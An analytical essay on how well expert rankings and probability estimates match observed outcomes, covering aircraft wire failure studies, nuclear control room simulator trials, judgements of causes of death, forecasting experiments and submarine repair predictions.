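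The method still needs two known probabilities. When none are available, Embrey and colleagues suggest that the judges estimate them, such as those for the best and worst conditions that could credibly occur in a real plant. The method then relies on direct estimates, which comparisons were supposed to avoid.

### The aircraft wiring study

Mazzuchi and colleagues applied the exponential model to wire failures in aircraft. Such failures can be serious. In January 1998, a chafed wire on a Boeing 767 led to electrical arcing in two bundles of wires. Failure records were too sparse to show how the risk varied with conditions. The researchers described a wire's environment by 13 variables, such as its thickness, its insulation and the vibration around it. Each variable had two to four levels, which gave 995,328 possible environments.

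They selected 15 of these and invited 14 wiring experts from airlines, manufacturers, regulators and the military to a one-day workshop. For each of the 105 pairs, the experts judged which environment would produce a failure sooner. Each expert made 210 comparisons, because they judged every pair once for "opens", such as broken conductors, and once for "shorts", in which a wire makes electrical contact with another wire or the aircraft's structure. The form shaded the differences between the two environments to make them easier to compare.

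The researchers removed experts whose answers contained about as many circular triads as random answers would. This excluded five experts from the analysis of opens and three from the analysis of shorts, leaving 9 and 11 respectively. The margin was small, as they excluded an expert with 100 circular triads from the analysis of opens but kept one with 97 in the analysis of shorts.

Removing near-random answers probably makes sense, but it also increases the estimated ratios, because guessing pulls every split towards 50–50. The cut-off therefore affected how far apart the environments appeared. The nine remaining experts still averaged 43 circular triads for opens, compared with about 16 for the nuclear instructors on a list of the same length.

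Both panels passed the test for agreement, and the researchers couldn't reject the Bradley–Terry model at the 5% level. The table gives the estimates for six of the environments, with joint 90% bounds in brackets. The rates for all 15 environments add up to 1, so only their ratios are meaningful.

| Environment | Distinguishing features | Opens | Shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Unsealed splice | 0.265 (0.150–0.420) | 0.102 (0.057–0.170) |
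| 13 | Polyimide insulation, tight bend | 0.158 (0.110–0.260) | 0.252 (0.160–0.430) |
| 2 | Thin alloy wire, very small bundle | 0.121 (0.060–0.260) | 0.085 (0.047–0.160) |
| 5 | Large bundle, corrosive fluid | 0.119 (0.068–0.190) | 0.150 (0.077–0.220) |
| 10 | Tight bend, low vibration | 0.048 (0.019–0.080) | 0.044 (0.019–0.075) |
| 14 | Thick aluminium wire | 0.008 (0.001–0.018) | 0.012 (0.004–0.019) |

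Mazzuchi and colleagues describe the separation between environments as two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold, but their own estimates are lower. The highest rate is about 33 times the lowest for opens and 21 times for shorts. The bounds allow a ratio for opens from about 8 to 420, so a hundredfold difference is possible.

The environments at either end of the ranking are clearly distinct, but those in the middle are not. Five environments have estimates for opens between 0.039 and 0.050, and their bounds overlap almost completely. The bounds reflect only the scatter in the experts' answers, because no expert said how sure they were. *Eliciting and Combining Expert Opinion* (Chinyamakobvu, 2015) lists the lack of any uncertainty assessment as a disadvantage of paired comparisons.

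### From fifteen environments to a million

To cover the other environments, the researchers needed a formula based on the 13 variables. They asked the experts to rate how much better or worse a wire's environment would become if one variable changed, and took the geometric mean of the ratings. They then used regression to relate the logarithms of the 15 Bradley–Terry rates to these ratings.

The formulas fit the data closely, with R² (the share of variation that the formula accounts for) at 0.9975 for opens and 0.985 for shorts. Each formula used ten of the variables and had only 15 data points, so a close fit was almost certain, as Mazzuchi and colleagues acknowledge. Their graphs plot "actual" against predicted failure rates, but the "actual" rates are the experts' own Bradley–Terry estimates, so a good fit shows only that the formula reproduces the experts' answers.

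We can make a stricter check by comparing the experts' ratings of single changes with the effects of the same changes in the formula. A later report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Development of the Electrical Wiring Interconnection System Risk Assessment Tool* (Linzey, Traskos and Mazzuchi, 2010), lists the ratings and the formula's coefficients for opens.

| Change | Experts' rating: failure rate multiplied by | Formula: failure rate multiplied by |
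|---|---|---|
| Add corrosive fluid | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Tight bend instead of gentle | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| High maintenance traffic instead of low | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Unsealed splice instead of none | 5.4 | 12 |
| Aluminium conductor instead of copper | 3.1 | 0.39 |

The experts and the formula agree well in the first two rows and differ by a factor of about two in the next two. In the last row, the experts rated aluminium as three times worse than copper, but the formula makes it less than half as bad as copper. The likely reason is that only one of the 15 environments had an aluminium conductor, and it also had thick wire and no conducting fluid. The regression couldn't separate these effects. An engineer who used the formula to choose a conductor would pick aluminium, against the experts' advice.

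### The anchor that didn't fit

These rates were still relative. In 2007, Mazzuchi and colleagues planned to convert them to absolute rates using failure data for environment 10, which matched the wiring of emergency path lighting, the lights that guide passengers to the exits. Airlines have to report failures of this lighting, but the researchers hadn't finished cleaning the data. They left a comparison with real failures in various environments as the next step.

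Linzey and colleagues completed the anchoring three years later. They counted 196 wire faults in the path lighting of two aircraft models across five airlines, and measured exposure as flight hours multiplied by feet of wire. They found about 11 open circuits and 4 short circuits per billion foot-hours. The rate of open circuits differed about twelvefold between fleets, and one fleet accounted for 101 of the 196 faults.

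The other systems on the same aircraft had 92 wire faults in total, although they contained more than 99% of the wire. Per foot-hour, path lighting had a recorded failure rate about 550 times that of all the other wiring. The experts had ranked path lighting's environment sixth out of 15 for opens and ninth for shorts. In their estimates, even the worst environment was less than six times as bad.

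Some of this gap comes from reporting. Crews check path lighting every day and must repair it if it fails, while mechanics often record wire faults in other places as faults in the attached device, or fix them without recording them. Linzey and colleagues also suggest that the experts placed environment 10 low because nobody explicitly told them it was the path lighting. The experts may have judged a list of properties without picturing the wires that passengers and maintenance crews disturb. If so, the failure data and the expert judgements described different things, and the anchor was invalid.

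As an alternative, Linzey and colleagues set the median environment's rate equal to the overall rate for all the wiring. This reduced every estimate by a factor of about 760 for opens and about 690 for shorts. The environments ranked in the same order under both anchors. The researchers built the higher set of rates into their software for assessing wiring risks, but warned that the scaling was questionable.

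They also wrote that the equations needed validation before anyone used them to certify aircraft. They proposed testing them against the US Navy's wire failure records, which had become more thorough in recent years. An analyst would describe several zones of an aircraft using the study's variables, calculate failure rates from the equations and compare them with the Navy's counts. No such comparison appears to have been published. Lectromec, which developed the software, markets it on its product page, *EWIS Risk Assessment Tool (EWIS RAT)*, as a way to show compliance with FAA wiring rules, though the company may have revised the equations since 2010.

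## Predicted and observed failures in nuclear control room simulators

Nuclear researchers have since tested predictions of failure on a larger scale than the 1984 trial, which covered four slips. In the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study, 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely control room crews were to fail at set tasks, and researchers compared the predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a simulator. Boring, Forester and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks had compared prediction methods with one another instead of with data.

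Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Each team used an established method rather than paired comparisons. In most of these methods, analysts judge factors such as training and available time, then convert the judgements into a probability of failure. Sorting a team's probabilities from highest to lowest gives its expert ranking.

### The crews and the accidents

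All the crews came from one plant and travelled to the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. Each crew consisted of a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant. They would have had more colleagues in an emergency at their own plant. The plant also used panels instead of computer screens, so the researchers trained the crews on the new controls first.

Both simulated accidents involved the steam generators. In these, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. In a steam generator tube rupture, a tube breaks and reactor water leaks out. The crew has to work out which of three generators is leaking, isolate it, cool the reactor, lower the pressure and then stop the emergency injection of water. In a loss of feedwater, the generators receive no new water and start to boil dry. If the crew can't restore the supply,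 it has to cool the reactor by "bleed and feed", which means pumping water into the reactor circuit and letting hot water out through relief valves.

Every crew faced an easy and a hard version of each accident. In the hard tube rupture, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing. In the hard loss of feedwater, the gauges on two of the three generators stuck above 12%. The procedure called for bleed and feed when two generators fell below 12%, so a crew that trusted its gauges would never have seen that signal. The procedure also kept the crews busy trying to get water from a pump too weak to deliver it in time.

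### What the study counted as a failure

A human failure event is a failure by the operators that matters to a plant's risk assessment, such as not isolating the leaking generator within 25 minutes. The researchers defined each event in advance so that every team would predict the same thing. Some of their limits were stricter than those in an ordinary risk assessment. In the hard tube rupture, all 14 crews eventually isolated the generator, but seven took too long, according to *The International HRA Empirical Study*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2014 final report. The failure rates therefore show how often crews missed these limits, and a plant's own risk assessment would use lower rates.

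The study's documents count the events differently. The tube rupture scenarios had nine events. For the loss of feedwater scenarios, the final report lists six, while the abstract of an earlier NRC volume counts four. The two extra events are joint events, in which a crew fails to start bleed and feed before the generators run dry and then fails again during the next 25 minutes. The final report also lists the early and late failures separately, so only four of its six events are distinct. The teams therefore had 15 probabilities to estimate, for 13 distinct events. The researchers could observe crews in 12 of those events, because only a crew that had failed early could fail late, and no crew failed early in the easy version.

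The table ranks these 12 by difficulty, separately for each accident, in the order the researchers adopted as their reference. Simulator problems reduced the number of loss-of-feedwater runs to ten.

| Task | Version | Crews that failed | Crews with problems (including failures) | Reference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tube rupture** | | | | |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that reads "closed" | Hard | 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 |
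| Identify and isolate the generator | Hard | 7 of 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Lower the pressure | Hard | 2 of 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Lower the pressure | Easy | 1 of 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Identify and isolate the generator | Easy | 1 of 14 | 1 | 5= |
| Cool the reactor | Easy | 1 of 14 | 3 | 5= |
| Cool the reactor | Hard | 0 of 14 | 4 | 5= |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve that reads "open" | Hard | 0 of 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Stop the emergency injection | Easy | 0 of 14 | 0 | 9 |
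| **Loss of feedwater** | | | | |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | Hard | 7 of 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Start it within the next 25 minutes | Hard | 0 of 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | Easy | 0 of 10 | 1 | 3 |

(NRC's summary says that every crew isolated the generator successfully in the easy version, but its results table counts one crew that exceeded the time limit.)

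The two relief valve tasks in *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) show how much a single instrument can affect a crew's performance. In both, a valve stayed slightly open after the crew had used it, and the crew had five minutes to order a second valve shut. All seven crews did so in time when the indicator correctly read "open", but all seven failed when it wrongly read "closed", and one still hadn't noticed the leak when the researchers stopped the simulation 41 minutes later.

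### How the researchers made the reference order

The easier tasks had too few failures to be ranked by count, since one failure in 14 runs is practically the same result as none. The researchers therefore also considered near misses and the difficulties that successful crews had. They reviewed video recordings and simulator logs, then agreed on an order.

The study was designed to be blind. The teams made their predictions without seeing how the crews had done, and the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions. A separate assessment group reviewed the predictions before it received any results. NRC states that the predictions did not influence the reference order and that nobody adjusted it during the comparison. But the assessment group helped to agree on that order after reading the predictions, so this part of the work was not blind.

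A more basic objection is that the reference order rests partly on expert judgement, so the study may have mostly compared experts with other experts, as the 1984 trial did.

The nine tube-rupture tasks make 36 pairs, and the observed failure rates put 30 of them in order. The reference order, which relied partly on judgement, agrees on 28 of these and treats the other two as ties. Kendall's tau between the two orders, corrected for ties, is 0.89. The top of the order needs little judgement, because crews failed in 14 of 21 runs of the two hardest tasks and in only 5 of 91 runs of the other seven.

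The objection is stronger for the easier tasks. NRC explains that stopping the injection ranks lowest because crews train for it and the procedure describes it well. An analyst could have written this without watching any runs. The number of near misses also depends on what the researchers chose to count. For isolating the generator in the easy version, the table lists one crew with problems, but NRC mentions four others that finished less than two minutes before the limit. Counting them would give five crews, more than for any task except the two hardest. The researchers also ranked the late failure in the easy loss of feedwater as the easiest event of that accident, although no crew was in a position to fail it.

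Yet failure counts alone would also have been misleading. Three crews met the limit in the hard loss of feedwater, but only one did so by realising that the gauges were wrong. The other two had raised the reactor's pressure through their own actions, and high pressure is another signal for starting bleed and feed. The counts include them as successes, and only the recordings show that they hadn't solved the problem the researchers had set.

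### How the predictions compared

Before comparing probabilities, the researchers estimated a range for each task's true failure rate. For the loss of feedwater they used a standard Bayesian calculation, which begins with a very broad distribution of possible rates and updates it with the observations. After f failures in n runs, the average of the updated distribution is

(f + ½)/(n + 1).

With no failures in ten runs, the estimated failure probability is about 0.045, with a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.17. Two teams' estimates could differ a hundredfold and both be consistent with this result. With seven failures in ten, the top of the range is only about twice the bottom. The study could therefore show that an estimate for a hard task was far too low, but it could hardly test the estimates for easy tasks.

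For the tube ruptures, the predictions as a whole followed the reference order for the four hardest tasks, and most teams gave the two hardest clearly higher probabilities than the rest. However, many estimates for those two were below the range. As a group, the teams did not clearly separate the other five tasks, but the crews' performance didn't separate them well either.

Individual teams predicted failures less accurately than the overall pattern suggests. NRC found that in many cases a team's probabilities did not follow the order of the observed failure rates. Some teams' estimates varied by less than a factor of ten across all the tasks, even though every crew failed one task and no crew failed some of the others.

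The teams also disagreed with one another about each task. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a 2016 paper on this study and its American successor, excludes the highest and lowest estimates for each task. The remaining estimates differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube ruptures and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. The teams may have learned from discussing the first tube-rupture results at a workshop before they analysed the loss of feedwater. The loss-of-feedwater tasks were also more alike, which may have contributed to the smaller spread.

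With differences this large, an analyst who takes one task's probability from one team and the next task's from another could easily get the order wrong, even if each team ranks the tasks correctly. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so adjusting for a method's usual bias wouldn't solve the problem. NRC warns that its results don't support the assumption that a particular method is inherently cautious, which regulators often make when they use that method to screen out minor risks.

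The 2016 paper uses graphs and words to compare the orders, but gives no rank correlation for any method. The final report quotes some probabilities from two teams that used the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program procedure (ASEP), a simplified version of Swain and Guttmann's method. One team was from the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and the other from NRC.

| Task | Team | Predicted probability of failure | Crews that failed |
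|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off a valve that reads "closed" | UNAM | 0.025 | 7 of 7 |
| Isolate the generator, hard version | NRC | 0.02 | 7 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure, hard version | UNAM | 0.025 | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure, easy version | UNAM | 0.004 | 1 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed late, hard version | UNAM | 0.312 | 0 of 7 |

UNAM's team gave the same failure probability, 0.025, to the valve task, which every crew failed, and to a task that two of 14 crews failed. If 0.025 were right for the valve task and the crews were independent, the probability of seven failures in seven runs would be about six in a trillion. The team gave a far higher probability to the last task in the table, which no crew failed. Bye and colleagues rated the agreement between UNAM's ranking and the crews' results in the tube ruptures as "moderately poor".

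The estimates were low because both teams assumed that a crew had nothing left to diagnose once it had opened the right emergency procedure. ASEP calculates the probability of failure by adding the probability that the crew misunderstands the situation to the probability that it makes a mistake when carrying out the response. The teams set the first probability to zero for the tube ruptures. But the hard version was hard mainly because the crews had to work out what was happening while they followed the procedure. Analysts who left this out had no reason to expect a valve that wrongly read "closed" to cause much more trouble than one that correctly read "open".

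UNAM's predictions improved for the loss of feedwater, when the team did include diagnosis in its analysis. The NRC thinks including diagnosis helped, but by then the team also had experience from the first accident.

NRC reports that some other teams identified many of the crew problems that later appeared in the simulator but gave low probabilities that did not account for them. This error differs from overlooking a problem, and a second reviewer could probably catch it by checking whether a team's probabilities match its written reasons. A reviewer could not do this with a purely numerical ranking, because it includes no written reasons.

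### When one failure was supposed to lead to another

For the loss of feedwater, the teams as a whole correctly expected more failures in the hard version than in the easy one. But within each version, they tended to give the late failure a higher probability than the early one, the reverse of the reference order.

| | Most likely | | | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference order | Early, hard | Late, hard | Early, easy | Late, easy |
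| Predictions as a whole | Late, hard | Early, hard | Late, easy | Early, easy |

The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Tau is still 0.33 if we exclude the late failure in the easy version, which the researchers never observed.

The error came partly from the way analysts treat successive failures. The late failure is conditional: it is the probability that a crew that has already missed the first deadline will miss the second one too. Analysts usually assume that such failures go together, because whatever misled a crew the first time may mislead it again. Many teams used a model from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, in which the analyst chooses a level of dependence and adjusts p, the probability of failing the second task on its own:

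| Level of dependence | Adjusted probability | If p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.51 |

Even low dependence raises the probability of failing the second task to at least 0.05, however easy that task is. A team that gave the early failure a probability of 0.01 and assumed moderate dependence would put the late failure at about 0.15, even if it thought the extra time made the task easier.

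In the simulator, the seven crews that missed the first deadline in the hard version started bleed and feed between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators had run dry. All seven met the second deadline, one with only a minute to spare. Once the generators were empty, the gauge readings became flat lines at different levels, which made it easier to see that some gauges had failed. The pump that had distracted some of the crews had also stopped. Two of the crews had suspected the gauges before the first deadline but acted too slowly to meet it.

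Seven runs are limited evidence. If the true probability of a late failure were UNAM's 0.312, seven independent crews would all succeed about 7% of the time. Estimates of 0.5 or higher are much harder to defend, because all seven crews would then succeed less than 1% of the time.

The 2016 paper suggests that the crews may have shown negative dependence, meaning that the first failure made the second less likely. No team had allowed for this, which is normal practice. But the data can't distinguish negative dependence from no dependence, because researchers would have to compare these crews with others that faced the same late task without having failed first, and by definition there are none. The results do show that a general rule about dependence can reverse a ranking when it doesn't account for what the crew learns between the two deadlines. NRC concludes that analysts rely too much on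 fixed features, such as whether the same crew uses the same procedure, and pay too little attention to new information and changes in the plant.

### Several teams with the same method

In the international study, a difference between two methods could have come from the analysts who applied them, because almost every method had only one team. A follow-up in the United States assigned two or three teams to each of four methods, with nine teams in all. It used a training simulator at an American plant and let the analysts visit the plant and interview staff. It had only four crews, and one of its five events never arose because every crew shut down the reactor by hand before the automatic system could. The other four were, in the reference order:

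| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the reactor coolant pumps' seals during a flood of alarms | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured generator after a loss of feedwater that masks the leak | 3 of 4 |
| Start bleed and feed despite a false flow reading | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured generator with no complications | 0 of 3 |

The NRC reports significant agreement between the two studies' findings. In the American study, the teams again tended to underestimate how often crews would fail the difficult tasks. Their estimates for most tasks differed by a factor of about 10 to 30. The probabilities mostly followed the reference order, but some teams ranked the second task above the first. This is weak evidence against those teams, because the number of crews that failed differed by only one between the two tasks.

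All nine teams correctly gave the uncomplicated tube rupture the lowest probability of failure. Their estimates also differed most on this task, by a factor of about a thousand, mainly because two of them were unusual. Some of the spread arose because two teams left out the chance that a crew would notice and correct its own mistake, although crews had two to three hours for the task. Those two teams' estimates were higher than that of a third team using the same method.

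Teams that used the same method did not always agree. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports that estimates from different teams were somewhat closer for ASEP and two other methods than for SPAR-H. For one of those three methods, this is true only if we discount a team that misunderstood the definition of a task. Each method had only two or three teams, so the paper rightly treats the comparison as inconclusive.

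ASEP was also the only method whose teams did not seem to underestimate the hardest task, although it had produced some of the clearest underestimates in the international study. A method's record on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether its next estimates will be too high or too low, particularly when different analysts apply it.

A plausible total can also rest on a mistaken explanation. For the task with the false flow reading, one ASEP team's estimate came mainly from the chance of errors in carrying out the response, but the researchers had designed the task so that the hard part was noticing that the reading was false. A plant that acted on this analysis might train its crews in the steps of bleed and feed when they needed practice in recognising a faulty instrument.

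## Expert rankings tested in engineering, medicine and behavioural experiments

Most tasks in the nuclear simulators produced too few failures to be ranked reliably by observed failure rate. Causes of death are easier to rank, because American statistics record thousands of deaths a year from many of them. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) used these statistics to check people's judgements of which of two causes of death was more common. The judges were lay people, 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers counted among the best-informed citizens in the community. The results don't measure how good experts are, but they show which kinds of pairs people get wrong.

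### How far apart the items must be

The researchers made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death. For each pair, the judges chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year. The students were right 71.3% of the time and the League members 76.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Accuracy depended heavily on the true ratio between the two death rates. The table groups the pairs by that ratio and leaves out five pairs that included smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949.

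| True ratio | Pairs | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2–1.6 | 22 | 50% | 51% |
| 1.85–2.4 | 11 | 58% | 65% |
| 4.8–5.5 | 10 | 75% | 83% |
| 9.4–11 | 10 | 73% | 81% |
| 15–22 | 11 | 76% | 85% |
| 46–55 | 10 | 80% | 83% |
| 92–105 | 10 | 82% | 87% |
| 920–1,100 | 7 | 86% | 91% |
| 8,200–120,000 | 10 | 95% | 98% |

On the 22 closest pairs, both groups were right about half the time, but they weren't guessing. Among the students, 99% knew that motor vehicle accidents killed more people than diabetes, although they killed only 1.4 times as many. On another close pair, 80% of students thought that accidents of all kinds killed more people than strokes, when strokes killed 85% more. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, because most students were wrong on 14 of the 22 pairs and most League members on 12.

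The splits were also a poor guide to how much more often one cause killed people than the other. The Bradley–Terry model would turn the students' 99–1 split on motor vehicles and diabetes into a ratio of 99, and their 59–41 split on asthma and botulism into a ratio of 1.4. But asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism.

Checking for contradictions would not have exposed these errors. The pairs contained 18 triads in which a judge could contradict themselves, and the median judge in each group did so only once. Most students judged accidents more common than strokes, strokes more common than emphysema, and accidents more common than emphysema. These answers are consistent with one another, but strokes are actually the most common of the three.

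A rank correlation can hide errors of this kind if the list is long and varied. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 40 students that motor vehicles killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from each of the other causes. We can rank the causes by the students' average estimates and compare this with the true order. Without motor vehicles and smallpox, 39 causes remain, and Spearman's rho is 0.94. That looks almost perfect, but the list runs from one death a year to 1.7 million. The correlations are much lower when we cut the list into five stretches:

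| True deaths a year | Causes | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | 7 | −0.63 |
| 48–451 | 8 | 0.52 |
| 677–3,690 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 7,380–38,950 | 9 | 0.13 |
| 75,850–1,740,450 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Whole list | 39 | 0.94 |

Each stretch has so few causes that none of the five correlations differs significantly from zero. Most of the 0.94 correlation comes from distinguishing very common causes of death from very rare ones, such as heart disease from botulism. A researcher could therefore raise a panel's rank correlation just by adding some obviously safe and obviously dangerous items, so the correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the items vary in risk.

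The students ranked the causes of death much better than they estimated the number of deaths. On average, they estimated that botulism killed 379 people a year, when the true figure was 2, and that heart disease killed 25,900, when the true figure was 738,000. Heart disease actually killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but only 68 times as many by the students' estimates.

### Familiar items and misleading samples

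There is only weak evidence that people rank familiar causes of death more accurately. Among pairs of causes with the same true ratio, the judges were only slightly more accurate when the causes were common (the partial correlations were 0.24 for the students and 0.19 for the League members).

One reason may be that people mostly hear about deaths through the news, which is a biased sample. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted how often causes of death appeared in the local daily newspaper. Homicide appeared 278 times, suicide 29 times and diabetes not at all, although suicide killed more people than homicide, and diabetes killed more than either.

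As a baseline, suppose we pick the cause with the higher newspaper count in each pair, and toss a coin if the counts are equal. On the 101 pairs without smallpox, this rule would be right 73% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the students and 77% for the League members. The rule would therefore do about as well as the human judges without using any medical knowledge.

The counts also help to predict which close pairs people got wrong. The table covers the 33 pairs with a true ratio below 2.5.

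| Newspaper count | Pairs | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for the more common cause | 15 | 70% | 74% |
| Equal | 7 | 42% | 44% |
| Higher for the less common cause | 11 | 35% | 38% |

This doesn't prove that the newspaper caused the errors, because dramatic deaths may attract reporters and also stick in people's minds for other reasons. When the researchers described these biases to a new group of people and asked the group to avoid them, the judgements did not improve.

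People do better when their everyday experience is a fairer sample. Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the test with 100 pairs of English words (which is more common in print?) and 95 pairs of occupations (which employs more people?). When the true ratio was above 2:1, people were more accurate about words and occupations than about deaths, and at 5:1 or more they were most accurate about words. The researchers suggest that this is because we see far more text than people at work, and even fewer deaths. Below 2:1, people made many mistakes about words and occupations too.

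An engineer's experience can be biased in the same way as a newspaper reader's. An engineer who investigates accidents sees many of the faults that cause dramatic accidents, but few of the faults that operators quietly repair.

### Experts against amateurs

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) compared experts with amateurs on the same ranking task. In the experiment, nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each alternation. The experiment had 18 versions, each with a different way of motivating the workers, such as payment by results, a gift to charity or a comparison with other people. About 550 workers did each version, so the observed order of the versions was much less noisy than the order in the simulator studies.

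The forecasters saw the average scores for three versions, which served as anchors, and predicted the other 15. They included 208 academics, mainly economists and psychologists. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) lists the average error for each group:

| Forecasters | Number | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 208 | 169 |
| PhD students | 147 | 171 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 187 |
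| MBA students | 160 | 198 |
| Online workers | 762 | 271 |

The average score was about 1,900 points, and the answer scale ran from 1,000 to 2,500. Random answers would have been off by roughly 400 points. Every group did better than that, and the experts' estimates were the most accurate.

The experts had no such advantage in ranking the versions. The rank correlation between one person's forecasts and the results averaged about 0.4 for both experts and amateurs. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts and ranked the versions by these averages, the correlation was 0.83 for the experts and 0.95 for the online workers.

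The two measures disagree because many online workers guessed too low across all the versions, which increased their errors without changing how they ranked the versions. DellaVigna and Pope fitted a model with two types of forecaster, one nearly unbiased and the other about 190 points too low on average. In this model, about 11% of the experts and 68% of the online workers belong to the second type.

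The gap is too small to show that online workers are better than professors at ranking. With 15 items, moving one item eight places in an otherwise perfect list lowers rho by 0.13, which is about the size of the gap, and the experts' average forecast did miss badly on one version, in which the workers received very low pay. The result still counts against the common defence that experts' rankings are sound even if their numbers are unreliable, because the experts here gave better numbers than the online workers but ranked the items no better.

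The usual signs of expertise did not identify the more accurate academics. Those with more citations were no more accurate, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics who had published on the subject of a particular version did not predict it any better, which is more evidence that familiarity is not enough. When asked who would do best, the academics wrongly expected highly cited experts to be more accurate.

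Averaging helped much more. The average of all 208 expert forecasts had an error of 93 points and beat 96% of the individual experts. Averaging five experts reduced the error from 169 to 114, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99. The pattern was similar for rank correlation. An organisation would probably get better forecasts by averaging those of five ordinary experts than by spending the same money on one famous expert.

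DellaVigna and Pope point out that the task was artificial and the forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. Experts might have a larger advantage where institutional or technical detail matters. But they also note that earlier researchers often found medical experts no more accurate than novices.

There is less evidence about risk itself. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes an experiment in which insurance underwriters judged the risk of death from various causes. The underwriters were only slightly better than lay people, even though they worked with data on such risks and the experimenters had designed the questions to resemble their jobs.

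The best-known evidence in favour of experts comes from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein. They argued that experts judge risk by likelihood and consequences, while qualitative features such as how dreadful a hazard seems distort lay people's judgements. Rae and Alexander report that critics objected that the small expert group included a geographer, a lawyer and a biochemist, few of whom could have known much about most of the hazards. Critics also noted that the experts differed from the lay groups in age, sex and education, and that the researchers had not fixed the "correct" values in advance.

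A review by Rowe and Wright covered eight other comparisons of experts with lay people. These showed that the groups gave different risk estimates, but none measured how accurate the estimates were. Readers could easily mistake the difference for evidence that the experts were right.

### Which repairs would hold

Experts can score well for accuracy and still rank items in the wrong order. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, score experts on how close their best estimates are to the truth, how often their ranges contain the true value, and how narrow those ranges are. None of these scores is based on comparing one item with another.

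The first score also depends on who else is on the panel, because the formula measures each error against the spread of everyone's answers. In the researchers' worked example, the true value is 30, and an expert who answers 12 gets a score of 0.24, where 0 is perfect. If the panel had included another expert who answered 300, the same answer of 12 would have scored 0.03. Readers therefore can't use this score to compare experts on different panels.

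*Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) tests expert rankings more directly, using the Explorer, an unmanned submarine that surveys the sea under Arctic ice. After sea trials revealed dozens of faults, five of the most experienced builders and users agreed on a probability that each planned repair would fix its fault. Two Explorers then made 20 missions, and the operators recorded which faults came back.

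| Experts' probability that the repair would work | Faults | Faults that came back |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9–1 | 22 | 0 |

The experts ranked the faults impressively well. Pairing each of the five faults that came back with each of the 40 that didn't gives 200 pairs. The experts gave the recurring fault the lower probability in 166 of them, the same probability in 23 and a higher one in 11. Unlike the judges who compared causes of death, these experts were predicting events that hadn't happened yet.

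The details make this result less impressive. According to Brito and Dawson's data, nobody carried out a repair for three of the five recurring faults. The experts had rated the planned repairs for these at 0.5 or lower, but the faults may have returned because nobody fixed them. Two of the three also came back on the same three missions, and the operators logged them as a single new fault each time, so they were probably the same problem.

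Whether anyone made a repair is a useful baseline, although an analyst would know it only later. Three of the five faults without a repair came back, compared with two of the 40 with one. On the 200 pairs, the experts score 89% and the baseline 78%, counting ties as half. For the two repairs that failed, the experts had given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, which is again the right direction. But with only two failures, one different outcome would change this result.

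The data can't show whether the experts' probabilities were too high or too low. The probabilities imply that 12 or 13 of the 45 repairs would fail, and there were five recurrences, but a fault can remain in the vehicle without appearing in 20 missions.

Brito and Dawson concluded that a prediction had to include the effort spent on each repair as well as the experts' probabilities. That is plausible, since a repair that gets more work is more likely to hold. But they collected the effort figures after most of the missions and fitted their models to only five recurring faults, so their conclusion is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the next vehicle.

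### Practice and feedback

A third explanation for accurate rankings is that experts learn from feedback. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, sets out what engineers need in order to become good at judging reliability. They must have seen enough similar cases, drawn from a fair sample, and found out whether their judgements were correct. The evidence available for each case must also help predict the outcome.

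These conditions are impossible to meet for the most reliable systems. Strigini gives the example of a claim that some software will fail less than once in a billion hours. To learn what such software looks like, an engineer would have to know several products that had achieved this rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating it for one product at the usual 95% confidence level takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

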